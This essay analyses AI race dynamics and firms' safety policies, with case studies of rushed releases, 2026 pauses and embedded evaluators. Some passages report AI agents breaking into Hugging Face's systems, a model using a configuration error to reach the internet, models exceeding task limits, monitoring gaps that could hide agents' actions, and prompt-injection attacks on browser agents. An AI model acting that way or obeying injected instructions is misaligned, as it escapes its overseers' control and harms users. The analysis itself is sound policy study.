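A firm might still take some of its rival's customers. If the rival's risk fell in proportion to the customers it lost, it would have to lose 44% of them before the firm's release lowered the overall risk. Taking customers could reduce harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud. It does less to reduce the risk of misaligned power-seeking, because a rival with few customers can still give its agent access to its own computers and research.

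The firm might instead make the rival's agent safer, for example by publishing its safety methods or leading customers to expect better protection. If both firms deploy, the rival's risk has to fall from 20% to about 11% just to cancel the risk the firm adds. The firm could also publish a safety method without releasing its agent, although it may need an agent to develop the method.

The claim that a rival will deploy regardless is a forecast, and a firm that wants to release has a motive to believe it. If the rival needs another year, deploying now brings the danger forward and gives up a year of safety research. The firm could instead finish its tests and deploy only if the rival does. Waiting would reduce its chance of displacing the rival, but the firm would avoid creating a danger if the rival never deployed.

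A firm also cannot easily know that its rival's agent is more dangerous, because it sees its own test results and few of its rival's. Joint testing could help. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) cites a 2025 pilot exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated the alignment of each other's models. Felstead also lists agreements to pause when a model breaches a safety threshold. Such agreements would weaken the claim that the rival will deploy anyway. But he warns that firms may avoid useful cooperation because they fear breaking antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors.

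The example also assumes that the two risks are independent. Carlsmith points out that the safety of different developers' systems can be correlated, for instance because alignment turns out to be easy or hard for everyone. If the agents share flaws, so that the firm's agent would cause a disaster only where the rival's would too, deploying both carries a 20% risk rather than 28%. The firm's deployment then lowers the overall risk if it has any chance of displacing the rival. Shared flaws strengthen the argument, but they make it less likely that the firm's agent is much safer than its rival's.

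Releasing an agent may also make the rival hurry, because the release shows what is possible and threatens the rival's sales. People in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to copy a rival's risky moves. If developers do the same, a firm that deploys an agent of doubtful safety to protect the public may make its rival's agent less safe.

### When many developers can build the same thing

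Carlsmith expects that once a few developers can build powerful planning agents, more and more will be able to, unless people actively prevent it. Some will be overconfident about their systems, care little about harm to others, or face little pressure from regulators and courts. If safety requires caution, the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will deploy a dangerous agent.

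Careful developers may deploy systems that fail their own safety standards because they expect competitors to deploy worse ones. If they refuse, the least cautious developers may end up with the most powerful systems, because they spend less on alignment and can improve their models faster. Carlsmith doesn't treat either outcome as inevitable, since responsible developers may also differ from careless ones in money and talent.

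He also warns that small risks add up, as carbon emissions do. If ten firms each deploy an agent with an independent 2% risk of disaster, the overall risk is about 18%, though each firm could truthfully say that it added little.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers that share the same goals and don't compete can release something they shouldn't. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when several well-meaning actors can each take a step that affects everyone. Only one of them has to act, so the most optimistic one effectively decides for the group.

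Suppose that releasing a certain kind of agent would be a mistake, and that five developers each have a 10% chance of misjudging this. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases the agent is about 41%. To reduce this to 10%, each developer's chance of misjudging would have to fall to about 2%.

Carlsmith mentions a similar problem, the winner's curse. If several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the highest bidder is often the one that overestimated the oil the most, so it tends to pay too much. Likewise, if a developer is the only one that considers its agent safe enough to release, it should suspect that it has made a mistake.

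The unilateralist's curse supports the claim that someone will deploy a dangerous agent, but less strongly than it may appear. Suppose a careful firm has four competitors, each with a 10% chance of releasing an agent that carries a 20% risk of disaster. If the firm holds back, the overall risk is about 8%. Its own agent carries a 10% risk, so releasing it would increase the overall risk even if doing so stopped all four competitors from releasing theirs.

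Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue that actors in this position should give weight to what the group would decide. If at least three of the five developers in the example had to approve a release, the chance of a mistaken one would fall from 41% to just under 1%. This works only if their errors are largely independent. If all five rely on the same faulty test, they will make the same mistake. Requiring all five to agree could also block a beneficial release. If each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing such a release, the group would block it 41% of the time.

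### OpenAI's promises about its rivals

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, commits the company to do the opposite of what the replacement argument supports in one situation. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead). OpenAI's stated reason is that a race late in AGI development could leave too little time for safety precautions.

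In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a firm that kept this promise would have no enmity towards a careful rival. But the promise does not cover careless rivals. Its wording also leaves room for dispute about which projects are careful and close to success, so a firm that considers itself the most careful may never decide that a rival qualifies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company prepares for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI announced this version, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that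 the clause drew criticism.

The clause avoids one weakness of the replacement argument because it applies only after a rival has released a system, not when OpenAI merely expects one to. The condition about overall risk is also demanding if OpenAI applies it strictly. Suppose a rival's system carries a 20% risk, and weaker safeguards would raise the risk from OpenAI's own system from 5% to 10%. The overall risk would rise from 24% to 28%. That increase of 4 percentage points compares with 5 points if the rival's system did not exist, so the rival's carelessness hardly reduces the risk that weaker safeguards add.

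The calculation changes if both systems offer the same dangerous help to the same people. If a criminal can already get instructions for making a weapon from a rival's model, a second model that gives the same instructions adds little danger. This reasoning fits biological and chemical weapons, one of the areas the framework covers, better than misaligned power-seeking, because an agent that seeks power is a separate source of danger whatever other agents are in use.

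OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the clause may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Such overhead makes it tempting to relax safety measures when competitors don't have the same burden. Legal duties are harder to relax in response to a rival. OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models subject to the European Union's AI Act.

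### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic originally rejected the idea that a rival's dangerous model could excuse its own. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules about catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

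In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic said it would ignore competitors' language models when measuring the danger of its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Even if their models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic said it would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

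By May 2025, Anthropic's pledge already depended more on what its rivals did. In that month's version, the company still promised to restrict deployment and pause training if it lacked the required protections. But a footnote allowed it to lower those requirements if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

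The footnote's justification is that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". As in the OpenAI example, this is true only if the two dangers largely overlap, the firm's own system adds little risk, or a disaster is already very likely. A forecast about a competitor is enough to trigger the footnote, which makes it looser than OpenAI's clause in that respect.

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its safety policy on 24 February. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it drops the general pledge to pause. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The company also rewrote the policy because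 it had found its fixed lists of required controls too rigid.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, explains the reasoning in more detail. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

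The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
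- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong case for safety, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless rival, which is where the danger is greatest in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Under the first, Anthropic would act like the leader in that model, which can be completely safe without losing the race if it is far enough ahead. Under the second, it would act like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model that hold back as long as their rivals do. But one careless competitor would release Anthropic from this second commitment, and so would a lack of evidence about a competitor's internal models.

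Anthropic can still pause by choice. It said so explicitly in an April policy update, and in the July version it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment applies (Anthropic, 2026). None of the revisions between April and July restored the earlier pledge. Anthropic also clarified in July that research sped up by AI would not meet the threshold for doubled progress if the overall pace stayed constant or slowed.

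### Whether a careful firm can lead by example

Those who defend the careful development of dangerous technology argue that a firm can do more good if it is among the developers of the most capable systems than if it is not. It can show that stronger safeguards are practical, advise governments from experience and study problems that appear only in the newest models. If it stops, its researchers and customers may move to less careful competitors.

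There is some evidence that companies' safety policies influence law. Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* credits company safety frameworks with helping to lay the foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This does not show that Anthropic had to release its most capable models to have that effect. If lawmakers borrow from companies, they may also adopt weaker standards after a company lowers its own.

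Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of version 3.0, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded safety commitments from any AI company were worthless. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. A firm that leads by example can also lead others to lower their standards. Anthropic's published recommendations for the industry may limit this damage, since they set out a higher standard even where the company does not promise to meet it alone.

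A more general objection is that every firm can believe it is the careful one. Felstead quotes public commitments to safe or responsible AI from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, and a similar statement of purpose from Anthropic. Suppose three firms each believe their own agent carries a 10% risk and the other two carry 20% each. At least two firms must be wrong. If each agent in fact carries an independent 20% risk, the overall risk is 49% if all three firms deploy, compared with 20% if only one does.

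A careful lab that enters the race also adds a competitor. In Gan's baseline, a third lab raises the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while making every lab's safety research 25% more productive lowers it by only 9. Under those assumptions, a third lab that improved the whole industry's safety research by that much would still leave the world in more danger than if it had never entered. The benefits of a careful lab's good example may therefore have to be large to offset the risk its entry adds.

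The objection that taking part intensifies the race is weaker against a firm already at the frontier. Its past research has already intensified the race, and leaving would not undo that. Leaving might also help a careless rival hire its staff. But a good reason to stay in the race does not necessarily justify having entered it, or releasing a particular agent now.

Fear of a careless rival can also be a reason to adopt common rules instead of releasing early. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, reports OpenAI's argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. The company proposed shared limits, with developers having to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one, but left the exact thresholds open.

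### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Researchers can test most of the argument's premises against smaller events, though they cannot count catastrophes to find out which firms made them less likely. When a careful firm delays a release, its rivals' launch dates may show whether they would have deployed at the same time anyway. After the firm releases an agent, sales data can show whether customers switched from riskier products or started using agents for the first time. If rivals then shorten their testing, the release probably made them hurry.

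Outside evaluators could run the same tests on every firm's systems, including those in internal use, to find out whose agent is more dangerous. Before each release, firms could also record how many serious incidents they expect. A firm that predicts fewer incidents than its rivals but has just as many is probably overconfident, and should trust its judgement less when deciding whether to go first.

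A firm's example matters if competitors adopt its safeguards sooner than they otherwise would, and keep them when they become expensive. Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is a partial test. If its old pledge was helping to keep standards up at other firms, those firms should have become more willing to weaken their own after the change. Even if they did, new laws and that summer's security incidents would make the effect hard to isolate.

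## Rivalry between firms: what the record shows

Race pressure caused a particular release only if three things are true:

- The firm had serious doubts about the product's safety before releasing it.
- A rival's move influenced the timing.
- Without the rival, the firm would have waited.

The three conditions distinguish race pressure from mistaken belief and externalities. Evidence that a firm would have waited is the hardest to find. The best available evidence is a launch date that executives brought forward, documents in which they explain why, or the firm's behaviour when its rivals were further behind.

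These tests can miss some race pressure. A firm in a hurry may have no doubts about safety because it stopped testing before it could find a fault. A general fear of rivals can also hurry a firm that isn't reacting to any particular launch. So competition may have influenced a release that fails one of these tests, but outsiders have no good grounds for saying so.

### The Bing chatbot and GPT-4o

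Microsoft began letting people try a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, one day after Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Within two weeks the Bing chatbot had threatened users and told a journalist that it loved him, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. At least one user had complained on a Microsoft forum of similar behaviour in November 2022, during an earlier trial. The New York Times' *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (2023) quoted an internal email in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

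The email is good evidence that Microsoft felt hurried, but one executive's email does not show that the company would otherwise have held the chatbot back. Nor is a forum complaint evidence that the people who approved the launch had serious doubts.

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. According to The Washington Post (July 2024), OpenAI's safety staff had to fit their tests into one week to meet the launch date, and the company planned the launch party before they had finished testing. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to present the model before Google's event. OpenAI denied cutting corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

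If these reports are right, OpenAI chose the release date because of a rival's schedule, and would probably have tested for some days or weeks longer otherwise. However, the staff's doubts were about the tests, not about a danger they had already found. OpenAI later rated the model's overall risk as medium, and its policy allowed release at that level.

### Shorter tests and later documents in 2025

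In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that testers had days to examine OpenAI's new models, down from months, citing eight people familiar with the work. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also said it had relatively little time to test o3, which OpenAI released that month. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

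This comparison between two periods at one firm is the closest the record comes to showing how OpenAI behaves without close rivals. GPT-4 kept its lead far longer than any later model, so OpenAI tested for longer when its competitors were further behind, as we would expect if race pressure shortens testing. But automated tests can now do in hours what once took weeks, and a model that improves slightly on a tested predecessor may need less testing than GPT-4, which was a large step up. The comparison therefore supports, but doesn't prove, the claim that OpenAI would have waited longer without rivals.

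Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, until 16 April. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model. Late publication makes it harder for outsiders to detect doubts inside a company, but it isn't evidence that Google had any, and no rival's launch explains the delay. A busy firm is likely to put off paperwork first because this doesn't delay the product.

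Anthropic was under similar pressure that year. A press feature copied on Readwise describes the company rushing to keep pace with competitors when a safety question came up days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic was also closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. Pressure from investors is hard to separate from pressure from rivals, because investors pay more for a firm that seems to be winning. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without meeting an earlier promise about its safety levels. Anthropic said a later policy had replaced that promise.

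### OpenAI's "code red" and DeepSeek V3.2

OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted in December 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, about three weeks after Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason for its date.

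OpenAI's emergency over the quality of ChatGPT is one of the clearest cases of a rival's product changing a firm's plans. It is not evidence that OpenAI accepted more danger, because the concern was product quality and OpenAI found the extra staff partly by delaying other products. A firm responding to a rival can take resources from safety work or from other projects.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in the same week as the code red. According to DeepSeek, V3.2 was only slightly behind the best American models. Its documentation mentioned no safety tests. Transformer said that DeepSeek may have run tests and not published the results, and that the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. Still, anyone could download V3.2, so DeepSeek could not have withdrawn it if someone had found a serious problem later.

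DeepSeek's V3.2 fits none of the criteria well. If DeepSeek skipped its safety tests, it had little basis for doubting the model's safety. Nothing on record connects the release date to a rival's launch or suggests that DeepSeek would otherwise have waited. It may have thought the danger was small or had too few staff to run the tests.

The release could still have made other firms less careful. Transformer argued that apparent negligence by DeepSeek strengthens the case for American companies to cut corners, since dangerous models will exist anyway. This replacement argument fails here unless an American release displaces DeepSeek's model, which people can keep using indefinitely. DeepSeek's silence about its tests was enough to prompt the argument, whatever tests it had run. Publishing a summary of them would have taken very little effort and might have reassured its rivals.

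### Browser agents

A browser agent reads web pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms for its user. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. For example, an agent with access to the user's email could read such a page and forward private messages to the attacker.

Perplexity released a browser with a built-in agent in July 2025, Anthropic began a trial of Claude for Chrome in August, and OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October. The makers knew about the danger of prompt injection. OpenAI's head of security publicly called it an unsolved problem the day after Atlas came out, and the company wrote in December that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

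When Anthropic began its trial, it reported that attacks in its own tests succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defences and 11.2% with them. At the lower rate, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one of ten independent attacks on an agent would succeed. Ordinary users rarely meet ten attacks, but an attacker can use the same attack on thousands of agents.

The doubts were real and public, and three launches in four months suggest that each firm was watching the others. It is much less clear that any of them would have waited without competition. If prompt injection has no complete solution, a firm that insisted on one would never release a browser agent. A monopolist might have waited until fewer attacks succeeded, or might have released the agent anyway and left users to bear the losses. Anthropic initially limited its trial to 1,000 customers, which shows that a firm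 with competitors could still release a risky product in stages.

The next table applies the three tests to all of these cases.

| Release | Serious doubts beforehand | Rival influenced the timing | Firm would otherwise have waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot (2023) | Some complaints | Probably | Plausible |
| GPT-4o (2024) | About the tests only | Yes, according to press reports | Probably, for days or weeks |
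| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | About the tests only | Plausible | Plausible |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | No evidence | No direct evidence | No evidence |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | No evidence | Plausible, though OpenAI denied it | Unclear |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (2025) | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Browser agents (2025) | Yes | Plausible | Unclear |

No release clearly meets all three. GPT-4o comes closest, and the harm at stake there was moderate.

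### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 the leading firms also held back several times while their rivals were close. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

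OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most eleven days.

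Reuters also reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests, and OpenAI held it back despite having close rivals.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the view that competition forces firms to release whatever they have. But the model had misbehaved visibly, and customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. A profit-seeking firm with no concern for the public might have shelved it too. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with an agent that passes every test but may still seek power, which is the case that worries Carlsmith.

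A company can pause and still be under race pressure. If OpenAI would have stopped for three months without rivals, but stopped for eleven days because Anthropic and Google were close behind, competition cut most of the pause. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long it wanted to stop.

Some of the security problems outlasted the pause. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

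OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had restarted three weeks earlier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slow disclosure makes restraint harder to sustain, because a rival that had slowed down to match OpenAI could have kept waiting throughout those three weeks.

California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and accused OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. These are allegations, and a company can want growth without fearing a rival. But a lawsuit can make public internal emails and launch plans that could show whether OpenAI would have waited without pressure from rivals.

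### The call to pace the frontier

Pressure to slow down also came from AI company employees, who signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter and Mills's quotes from anonymous employees together suggest that doubts about safety are common among people who build the models. Neither can show how executives weigh those doubts when they choose a launch date.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, linked to the letter in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He added that commercial incentives could make the risks worse by setting off a "race to the bottom". He defines pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders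 confirm that they are, not as stopping training.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support because they are legally difficult.
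3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work without taking away developers' commercial advantage. In effect, he was saying that his own firm would move more slowly if its rivals did, which is what race pressure means. But this is only his testimony, and it concerns the general pace of development rather than any particular release.

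Rivals responded warmly. Altman agreed, said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, and promised to admit evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump, however, rejected a slowdown.

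Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, endorsed the call. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would still leave firms free to race on research.

Critics questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for market share and investors' money is likely to produce bad outcomes. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. His suspicion makes economic sense, since a limit on everyone's pace can preserve the leader's advantage. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an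 AI video start-up, objected to Amodei's later proposals for legislation. Le Pogam said that rules only rich firms can afford to follow would let those firms keep others out.

A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. What the firms did next is a better guide than Amodei's motives to whether his call was more than talk.

### Whether outside evaluators arrived

Both firms gave evaluators access within about two months. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic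 cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what they cover.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations and announced them on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations' tasks are more limited, as the next table shows.

| Evaluator | Firm | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
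| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, employee-like access |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Narrow access, needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Look for models undermining their own alignment or control | Six people for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Assess alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
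| Transluce | OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo Research announced its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce announced its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly how OpenAI limited its work.

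Altman had promised employee-like access, and many researchers think OpenAI has not provided it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

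Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but thinks OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the September White House accord and did not mention the pledge. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he adds that Anthropic's arrangement also falls short of full employee-like access, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect.

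Amodei would call this episode a race to the top, in which a firm adopts a good practice and its competitors follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he encourages such races by asking recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so, but he offers no figures. Mowshowitz points out that applicants may praise a practice to please Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of how much recruits care about it.

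OpenAI made its pledge right after Anthropic's, which fits Amodei's account. But both companies had signed the accord, and OpenAI was facing public anger over its agents. Competition may have led OpenAI to make the pledge and politics may have led it to follow through, or politics may explain both. OpenAI's narrower version suggests that companies are more likely to copy the visible part of a rival's practice than the burdensome part.

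Evaluators can already show rivals how fast a firm is moving. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive had called for pacing two months before the estimate. OpenAI's programme concentrates on alignment and monitoring, so it may not show Anthropic how fast OpenAI is moving.

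### Anthropic's delay, and the models that kept coming

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next major model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

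Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted the internal use of one while it continued testing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. There is now a 14-day wait before a new model that advances the state of the art can be used to help develop its successors.

Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks substantial because leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is small compared with the acceleration that METR measured. If a new generation of models used to take twelve months and now takes six, a six-week delay lengthens that only to about seven and a half months.

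Meanwhile, Anthropic kept launching products, announcing Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing their most advanced models after promising to slow down, and that they said they meant to moderate the pace, not stop. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. It did so despite Hassabis's support for pacing, but before Anthropic announced its delay, so these launches do not show how Google responded to that delay.

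None of these releases proves that a firm broke its word, since pacing in Amodei's sense allows new models that are safe enough. Outsiders can't easily tell a paced release from an ordinary one, so a firm that slows down while still releasing models frequently gives its rivals little reason to slow down too.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced, after the company had raised $81 billion in its first public share sale on 19 November, ABC News reports. One day's price change is weak evidence, particularly for a company that had been listed for less than two weeks, but it counts against the idea that financial markets always force an AI firm to hurry.

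Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes makes such sacrifices and sometimes doesn't. He also objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example makes others race too. Amodei acknowledges this tension, but thinks a firm's example is more persuasive when the firm is ahead.

Others consider the proposed slowdown too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a member of Congress, who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

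### Lessons from medicines and aircraft

Carlsmith mentions drug companies as competitors whose safety standards have held. They routinely spend years on trials, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

The 2020 race for a COVID-19 vaccine put this restraint under unusual pressure. That September, the heads of nine competing companies publicly promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. The same week, AstraZeneca disclosed that it had paused its trials worldwide after a participant fell ill. Its American trial did not resume until late October, while Pfizer and Moderna continued theirs.

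Companies gave up little by making that promise, because regulators would probably have rejected a vaccine without such trials. A firm that cut its trial short would have gained little, so companies didn't have to trust their competitors' good intentions. In most places, AI developers can release a model without anyone's approval, and a developer that skips a test gets to market sooner.

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, a few months after a competing drug, Celebrex, came out. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller, but Merck did not withdraw Vioxx until 2004. Rivalry with Celebrex may have contributed to the delay, although the profits from Vioxx would have been a reason to keep selling it even without a competitor.

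Boeing's 737 MAX is a stronger example of race pressure than any AI release so far. Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its main short-haul aircraft, in December 2010. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks it committed to putting new engines on the old 737.

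The 737 MAX's new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing a reason to play down the changes. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings set off the software in two crashes that killed 346 people.

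In its final report in 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives listed pressure to compete with Airbus among the causes of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, along with wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, concealment by Boeing and weak oversight. The committee found that a test pilot had responded dangerously slowly to a simulated fault in 2012, and that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the flight-control software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

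The MAX clearly meets the test of timing, and Boeing would probably have acted differently without competition from Airbus. It is less certain that the people who approved the aircraft had serious doubts, because the warnings came from individual employees. Competition affected the design mainly through cost and the promise that pilots would need little new training. Lack of time mattered less, since the MAX entered service almost six years after its launch. Researchers who look for race pressure in AI only by counting days of testing could miss similar compromises in design.

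Several differences explain why these industries have mostly stayed safe and why AI may not:

| | Medicines | Aircraft | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Required, after trials on people | Required, with some checks delegated to the maker | Not generally required |
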